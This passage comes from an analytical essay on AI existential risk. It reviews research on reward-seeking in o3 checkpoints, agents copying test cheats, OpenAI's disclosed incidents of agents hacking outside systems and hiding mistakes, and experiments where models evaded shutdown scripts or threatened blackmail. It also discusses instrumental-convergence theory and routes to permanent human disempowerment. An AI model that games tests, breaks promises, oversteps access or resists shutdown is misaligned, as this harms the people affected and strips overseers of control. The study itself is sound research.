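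This second case is harder to detect because a reward-seeker and an aligned model do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models learned about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, that described an invented preference. In one version, graders rewarded one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and compared how the copies wrote code.

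They needed a conflict because a model that merely learned that graders like double quotation marks might infer that users like them too. It would then use double quotation marks to please the users. If R is how often a copy shows some feature, the measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly used the difference in log-odds to compare features, because the features start from very different frequencies. The log-odds of a rate R is ln(R / (1 − R)).

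The researchers applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at four stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even fictional European laws. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

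In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
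|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late version's 87 per cent rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents that praised task completion did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. After reading the other set, a model that usually broke its promises nearly always kept them. This is limited reassurance, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

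There are several reasons for caution. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models OpenAI releases. The trend was clear on two of the four main programming evaluations but mixed on the other two. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, not to the method.

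The effect may also be specific to some training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not produce reward-seekers.

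### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of when reward-seeking emerges could explain why two training runs differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

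An earlier and simpler model, in the online post *Physics of RL*, helps to show why. It resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that involve reward-seeking, r₁ the average reward of those attempts and r₀ the average reward of the others. In the simplest case, p grows at the rate

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Reward-seeking spreads during training as long as it earns more reward than ordinary ways of doing each task. But the model also gets better at those ordinary ways, and once they earn as much reward, reward-seeking stops spreading.

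For example, suppose that one attempt in 1,000 involves reward-seeking at first and that these attempts earn 0.4 more reward than the others. Suppose also, for simplicity, that this advantage stays constant until ordinary skill catches up and then vanishes. If all the training is on one kind of task and ordinary skill catches up after 10 units of training, reward-seeking levels off at about 5 per cent of attempts. If the training is instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each ordinary skill gets a tenth of the practice and needs 100 units to catch up, but reward-seeking gets practice on all ten. After 20 units, it accounts for about 75 per cent of attempts.

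The example works only if reward-seeking earns more at the start and what the model learns about it on one task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary skill doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. One commenter on the post objects that if reward-seeking relies on ordinary skill, a model would do better to keep improving that skill. The commenter also notes that arithmetic is useful across many tasks. Varied training may therefore favour general skills of every kind, most of them harmless.

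If the prediction is right, goal misgeneralisation is harder to fix. Varying the position of the coin works because it creates levels where going right brings no reward. No variety of tasks does the same for reward-seeking, because an accurate grader gives a reward-seeker full reward on every task. Højmark and colleagues observe that training then has nothing to penalise.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

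Agents can also pick up bad behaviour without further training. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

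Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced much of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

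Seeing a teammate cheat had a larger effect. When the record showed the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat made copying less common but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these verdicts (34 per cent) still cheated.

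Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater and no verdict on the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

None of this shows that the agents acquired a new goal, since their weights never changed. Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. In one older model, cheating fell from 86 to 44 per cent when the record included a note that the test was faulty. It could also be true that the record showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why some copied cheats that had been rejected.

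The set-up was also unusual in that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass. Behavior varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Ordinary training can evidently produce a model that resists this kind of pressure.

### What OpenAI's agents have done

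Incidents outside experiments are harder to dismiss as contrived. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the cases occurred during training or evaluation and included attempts to conceal mistakes, invent data and act without permission. One involved an agent "removing the 'obligation to be subservient'", in the words of the headline to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

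Some incidents affected outside organisations. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes the best known, in which an OpenAI agent acting on its own hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

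By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

These cases show that agents sometimes go beyond what anyone has authorised, with real consequences. They do not show how often this happens, because OpenAI has published a list of incidents but not the number of tasks that its agents completed without trouble. What the agents were pursuing is also unclear. An agent that breaks through a barrier to finish its work may have no goal except the one a user gave it. On this view, the agent is too persistent rather than secretly following a plan of its own.

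Over-persistence would still be a product of training. If a grader rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalise trespassing, an attempt that gets around a barrier earns full marks while one that stops there earns nothing, so training will favour agents that treat limits as obstacles. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, respect for other people's systems is a feature that the objective leaves out. Attempts to hide mistakes fit this explanation too, since a concealed failure can score better than an admitted one. The incidents are therefore better evidence of flawed rewards than of agents developing goals unrelated to their tasks.

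### Telling a goal from a habit

Training can produce a goal or only a habit, and the difference matters because the argument about power-seeking requires a system that persists when circumstances change. Developers can often remove a habit by changing the circumstances it is tied to, whereas a system with a goal, such as Stockfish, finds another way to reach it.

One test of whether a model has a goal is whether its different actions serve the same end. The late version of o3 does fairly well on this test. It changed its coding style, kept or broke promises, and falsified or refused to falsify reports depending on what it believed about the grader. Unrelated habits would not explain why all three shifted in the same direction.

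Another test of a goal is whether the behaviour continues when the context changes. By this test, the cheating in Vaid's experiments looks much more like a habit than a goal. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

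How easily developers can train a behaviour away is a less reliable guide. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right was shallow in that relocating a few coins prevented it. But retraining a reward-seeker may change only what the model believes the grader rewards in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers therefore need to test a correction in situations that look nothing like the ones they used to make it.

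Even a firmly established reward-seeker might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification while it waits to pursue something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the first. A model with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning about when to stop pleasing the grader, and that reasoning might fade because training never requires it. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot tell the two apart, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it has power over them. They would behave differently only once they believed that no grader could affect what they cared about.

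## Why very different goals could lead to the same pursuit of power

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that only tries to finish a program have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal once someone switches it off. Both might also do better with more computing power or wider access to other systems. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same is true for a great many goals. If the thesis is true, people can predict part of what a misaligned system would do without knowing its goal.

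### The means that goals have in common

In 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his prediction that, without special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but it can't win games while switched off, and more computing power lets it search more moves. Omohundro's list of such tendencies includes self-improvement, self-protection, keeping goals stable, acquiring resources, being rational, and avoiding counterfeit success (registering a win without winning).

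Bostrom's 2012 list consists of self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often add keeping one's options open, and some define power that way.

In his definition, Bostrom claims that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow denies that this follows. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

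David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the risk argument needs a much stronger claim than either of Bostrom's, namely that agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The chess robot example supports the claim that power is useful, but further argument is needed to show that catastrophe would follow.

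### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. A small decision problem illustrates the main idea. An agent can press a button that shuts it down for good, or walk to a junction with three doors. Each door leads to a different room, A, B or C, and the agent stays for ever in the room it picks. The four possible outcomes are therefore off, A, B and C.

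Suppose each ending gives a reward at every step, the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. The time it spends at the junction then doesn't affect the average, so the best policy is to go to the ending with the highest reward. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. It does so because three of the four endings lie beyond the junction, not because anything in the problem makes shutdown unpleasant.

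The result does not depend on random draws. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, staying on is best. This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They start from any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Whenever one arrangement makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with room A's makes staying on best, so the arrangements that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on.

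Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, since a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

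In richer environments the imbalance can be far greater. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes in one final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual scoring.

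### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best possible policy and knows exactly what state it is in, in an environment with a finite number of states. The main result about shutdown also requires the agent to care only about its long-run average reward. A completely impatient agent in the example would compare the next reward from shutdown with the next reward at the junction, and under the same random draws it would choose shutdown half the time. The options on one side must also contain a matching copy of the options on the other, and irregular real environments may lack this symmetry.

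Even in such tidy problems, the best policy does not always lead to more power. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one route has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3. The less powerful route is still best twice as often, because the route with more options is a detour for most goals.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and Clark describes later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers a broad class of decision procedures whose goals someone could change. An agent can therefore be far from optimal and still tend to seek power. The extensions still rely on counting goals, or rearrangements of goals, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this, since designers usually try to specify good reward functions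 rather than choosing them at random.

### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* tests the counting argument with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which an agent's makers let it enter instead of switching it off. Dreamland is a network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, and the agent can never leave it. If nine such states replace the shutdown state in the example above, there are 12 possible endings, nine of them in Dreamland. An agent with random rewards therefore enters Dreamland three times in four, by the same arithmetic that led it to avoid shutdown.

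Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could easily remedy the danger. If agents would instead see that counting sheep in nine ways is much like being off, we can no longer predict what they will do from the number of states.

Defenders can reasonably give the second answer and explain why the states are alike. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world can do a great deal to advance it while free to act, but nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. This rescues the intuition behind the theorem, but only by assuming that the agent's goal concerns the outside world. A system that cared only about its own internal states might be content to stay in Dreamland.

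Thorstad also questions whether conclusions about rearranged goals apply to real agents. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could in theory have had the opposite values, but upbringing and experience made that unlikely, so it doesn't follow that the person was lucky. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options greatly increases the number of ways to do wrong, but it doesn't make the person more likely to do wrong.

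Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer this point by taking training into account. They considered every reward function that would lead an agent to behave optimally in the situations it met during training. These functions can still differ in situations the agent never met. If one of them favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits training equally well. This second function opposes shutdown, provided the agent is patient enough. When there are many such states, far more functions oppose shutdown than favour it.

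Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this yields a probability only if training is equally likely to produce every reward function that fits. He gives the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person can leave it, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but the fact that three of the four options are bad does not mean there is a 75 per cent chance the person will behave badly. Similarly, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

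Training does not pick at random among the goals that fit the training data. The CoinRun experiments support this, but they are less reassuring, because agents generally learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Some of what a system learns carries over to new situations and some does not, so the number of bad goals that fit the data is a poor guide to the danger, as is the developers' intention to train a good one.

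### What random desires would do

Even if goals were random, the case for convergence on Bostrom's list would be mixed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a means as convergent if a "random agent" is likely to choose it. This agent has randomly generated preferences over outcomes and always maximises its expected satisfaction. Gallow uses a similar agent, called Sia. He assumes that her expected liking for every outcome is the same, that her actual liking is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and that her liking for one outcome is independent of her liking for the others.

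Given any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them involves survival or great wealth. With three or more options, she can be more likely to choose some than others, but each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her choice, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.

Gallow does find three biases. Under a slightly stronger assumption, Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over outcomes she likes and dislikes, so it is rarely extremely good. In one of his examples with three options, her probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. She also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices, and to keep her present desires.

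The bias towards more choices agrees with the theorem. An agent at the button compares shutdown with the best of three rooms, and the best of three outcomes is usually better than a single one. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, she is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more decisions. He also doubts that removing humanity would keep more options open, since people create many of the decisions an agent gets to make.

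The bias towards keeping desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between outcomes a and b, and can first change her desires to guarantee that she picks a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of the two she now likes better. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, in which she has a and different desires. If her liking for all three outcomes comes from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times in three. An AI system that reasoned like this might resist retraining.

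*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents would tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a step that any of its goals requires. This may well be right about an agent that drifts away from a goal, but it seems less convincing about one that decides today whether to accept retraining tomorrow. That agent still has the old goal and can foresee that retraining would leave it unachieved.

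Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, because a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He recommends empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have.

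Clark's reply does not rely on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent shut down early will achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. So an agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no value in human correction, always has something to gain from making intervention less likely. This argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." The agent may give up less by complying with people, or becoming indispensable to them, than by removing them.

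### How much power is worth to an agent

Agents can care about several things at once, so it matters how strongly they want power. Heylighen objects that convergence scenarios assume one overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans lack. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to such doubts, observe that a state may seek power without trying to destroy its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system could similarly want power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity for it.

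A rough inequality shows what is at stake. An agent gains by taking power from people if

p × G > C + L

where p is the chance of success, G is how much more of its other goals it could achieve, C is the cost of trying and L is how much it minds that people lose control. Suppose that L is 1,000, C is negligible and p is one half. If extra resources can add at most 100 to the agent's other goals, the left side is 50 and the agent has no reason to try. If each unit of resources adds 10 with no upper limit, taking power becomes worthwhile once it brings in more than 200 units.

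A misaligned system could become dangerous because it gives too little weight to human control or because its other goals can absorb almost unlimited resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls the first problem "catastrophic underweighting" and the second "rapid swamping". Thorstad points out that ordinary misalignment need not involve either. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no evident reason to overthrow anyone.

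He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that looks for a cure for cancer by giving everybody tumours. GPT-4o refused to do this to speed up its research and gave sensible moral reasons. But answering a question about a plan is different from carrying out a long task in which the harmful step is useful and nobody has asked about it.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which an agent might do in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent that avoids shutdown would go on to take control, which is the step that matters most for existential risk.

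Thorstad's standard, however, may be higher than the risk argument requires. He asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. That premise could still be true even if most agents need not seek such power, although a defender still has to explain why some would.

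### Requests to shut down

Much of the dispute concerns shutdown, because people could stop a misbehaving system if it let them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One condition is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button, apart from its consequences.

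Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked, because his preferences depend on whether anyone has asked. A request also carries information. A system that cares about people might estimate that its current plan has a 99 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm. The expected benefit is 4.9 units, so it continues. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the chance of harm to 5 per cent, the expected benefit falls to −15.5 units, and the system prefers to shut down.

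This reasoning works for a system whose goal takes the harm into account. If the goal counted only the 10 units and left out whatever would be harmed, the system would learn from the same request that someone was about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume such indifference, but he wants them to argue for it. He notes that the difficulty of making a system do everything we want does not show that it would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop.

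Researchers have tested how real models respond to the prospect of being shut down. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

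Nobody had given these models a goal of surviving, but having a task was enough to make them resist shutdown, as Omohundro would have expected. Clearer instructions mostly stopped the resistance. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2 per cent of runs. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent, but this fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over literally any other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance, and so did telling them that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A strong drive to survive would hardly disappear after that explanation. The models seem to have been trying to reconcile two instructions, although their first attempt usually favoured the task.

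Thorstad draws only limited conclusions from these results, partly because the maths task involved no serious harm. He also warns against remedies with large drawbacks for a problem that may be small. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they do not try to prolong their own operation. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. The trained agent does so only about half the time, because it chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long game offers. It therefore gives up some coins, but the work shows that training can remove an incentive to keep running, at least in toy worlds.

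### Long tasks and large numbers

Gallow gives the example of a modest goal, delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. A goal of increasing a company's profits every year has no such end, and more money, computing power and influence could keep helping indefinitely. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents that are mathematically certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain about their goals will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of goals. Neither conjecture is a theorem, but they suggest which goals ought to cause concern.

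Developers have commercial reasons to train systems on long tasks. An agent on a week-long project fails if it runs out of budget, loses access to a server or stops halfway. If training rewards only finished projects, it will tend to favour agents that secure what they need and work around interruptions. Defenders of instrumental convergence therefore have a reason to expect such behaviour without assuming random goals.

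The reply has limits, because a week-long project is still finite, and an agent could secure a server for the week and hand it back afterwards. Developers can also penalise agents that use more resources than they need or ignore a request to stop. Training on long tasks clearly favours persistence, but it is much less certain whether it also produces goals that outlast the task. That probably depends on what else the developers reward.

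Defenders can also argue that a small bias towards seeking power can be enough for an incident when there are many systems. If each system had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking power harmfully, the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 systems, it would be over 99 per cent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because developers deploy many copies of the same model. Large numbers make isolated incidents likely if the systems vary. If all the copies share one disposition, the chance of power-seeking may stay near one in a thousand, but it would involve every copy at once. Whether power-seeking could succeed against people who resist it is a separate question.

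### How OLMo-3 changed during training

If reinforcement learning generally pushes models towards instrumental goals, models should pursue those goals more often as training proceeds. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. The model was trained first to imitate good answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

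The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks test for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also scored every answer.

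| Version of OLMo-3-7B-Think | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in that stage and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the imitation stage and the final version, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end.

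The decline is better established than the early peak. At step 200 the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of answers, so the 46 per cent figure depends heavily on which judge is right. The evidence for the decline is still only moderate. The paper reports slightly different significance levels for the same kind of test (p = 0.015 and 0.009), but all are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also found that a simple effect of harmful wording in some of the prompts did not explain the trend.

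It is less clear what the benchmark measures. Some prompts practically invite the behaviour. One tells the model that climate sceptics may disrupt a conference and asks it to include any steps that "humans may not immediately notice." The models only wrote answers, so the study could not show whether they would act on them. The researchers also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which may have cut short the responses of models that reason at length.

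Alparslan and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming problems offer little direct incentive to gather resources or resist shutdown. If so, the result is good evidence against a crude version of the thesis, that any successful reinforcement learning makes models seek power. It is also consistent with vigji's failure to find growing reward-seeking in the same family of models. But it provides little evidence about training on long projects in which money, access and continued operation would help, which is where defenders of the thesis would expect the effect.

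### How little the argument needs

The existential-risk argument doesn't need the claim that most possible goals lead to power-seeking, and probably shouldn't rely on it, since nobody has shown how to turn a count of possible goals into a probability. For a much weaker version of the argument, it is enough that some of the systems developers train and deploy will have goals that extra resources or longer operation would advance well beyond the task at hand. At least some of those systems must also give human control too little weight to outweigh the gain, and encounter situations where taking power looks feasible and has little downside.

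This version is about what training produces, so experiments can count for or against it. The most informative experiments would take agents trained on long tasks, give them a real opportunity to gain resources they do not need, and then clearly tell them to stop. If the agents reliably gave the resources back and shut down, Carlsmith's fourth premise would lose much of its support. If some of them kept working towards their goal instead, defenders of the premise could argue for it without assuming that goals are random.

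## From power-seeking to a permanent loss of human control

An AI system that seeks power may not get much of it. People foil most attempts to seize power, and they recover from most disasters. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that harmful power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly everyone, therefore needs a separate argument.

### What makes a loss permanent

When an AI agent causes an accident, such as wiping a hospital's records by mistake, nobody is trying to make the harm worse. A large disaster may kill millions of people, but the survivors can rebuild and change course. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes a hypothetical AI system that wipes out half of humanity, and suggests that the survivors would surely ban AI for good. That would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if people could still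 decide what to do next.

Disempowerment leaves people alive but takes that decision away from them. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, from a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy as existential, but not a loss of control alone. On the broader definition of existential catastrophe, either loss can count if it is permanent.

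*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats losing control as less than catastrophic if the AI goes on improving human welfare. It suggests that such an AI is arguably better than one that people control but that sometimes acts against their interests. But people who cannot overrule an AI have no remedy if it changes, or if they misjudged it from the start.

Extinction is obviously permanent. It is less obvious why disempowerment would be, since human tyrannies end. Rulers die, and all of them depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey. An AI system need not age, and it could copy itself. If machines also supplied its labour and weapons, a strike or mutiny could not threaten it. But a system that still needed people to repair its power stations would be vulnerable, however intelligent it was. Whether disempowerment is permanent therefore depends on who or what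 keeps the physical economy running, as well as on the system's intelligence.

### One system, many systems, or a slow handover

In the oldest version of the argument, one system gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that everyone else together cannot stop it. It would have to pull far ahead before others noticed or caught up, probably by improving itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect that it would at first act on the physical world through people or remote-controlled machines such as drones, so it would not need an army of robots at the outset.

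AI systems might not need superhuman intelligence to take control from people if there were enough of them. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, run large parts of the economy and control weapons. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, likewise argue that AI could threaten human existence without being superintelligent or even fully general. A takeover would require enough AI systems to act together against people. Copies of one model might do so simply because they reason alike, but systems from rival companies would need some reason to cooperate.

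Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that control could also pass to AI through small steps, without any seizure of power. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some influence even over institutions that care little about them. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper, faster AI gains on its competitors, so the competitors follow. A government that hesitates to adopt AI falls behind its rivals. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but as AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

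Critch and Russell, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, describe a scenario in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker. Eventually, automated industries could sustain an economy without people, "which in turn leads to the death of humanity".

This route doesn't require any system to seek power, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks, so doubts about instrumental convergence don't weaken the argument. Its weak point is the assumption that people would keep failing to act for years while they could still use votes, laws and taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the argument also assumes AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Serious disorder could interrupt that progress by breaking the long supply chains that advanced chips depend on.

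The assumption matters especially for a variant that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls accumulative. In this variant, AI-related damage to economic and political systems builds up until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse might well stop the AI too. Slow and sudden routes can also combine. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

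### Why MIRI expects extinction

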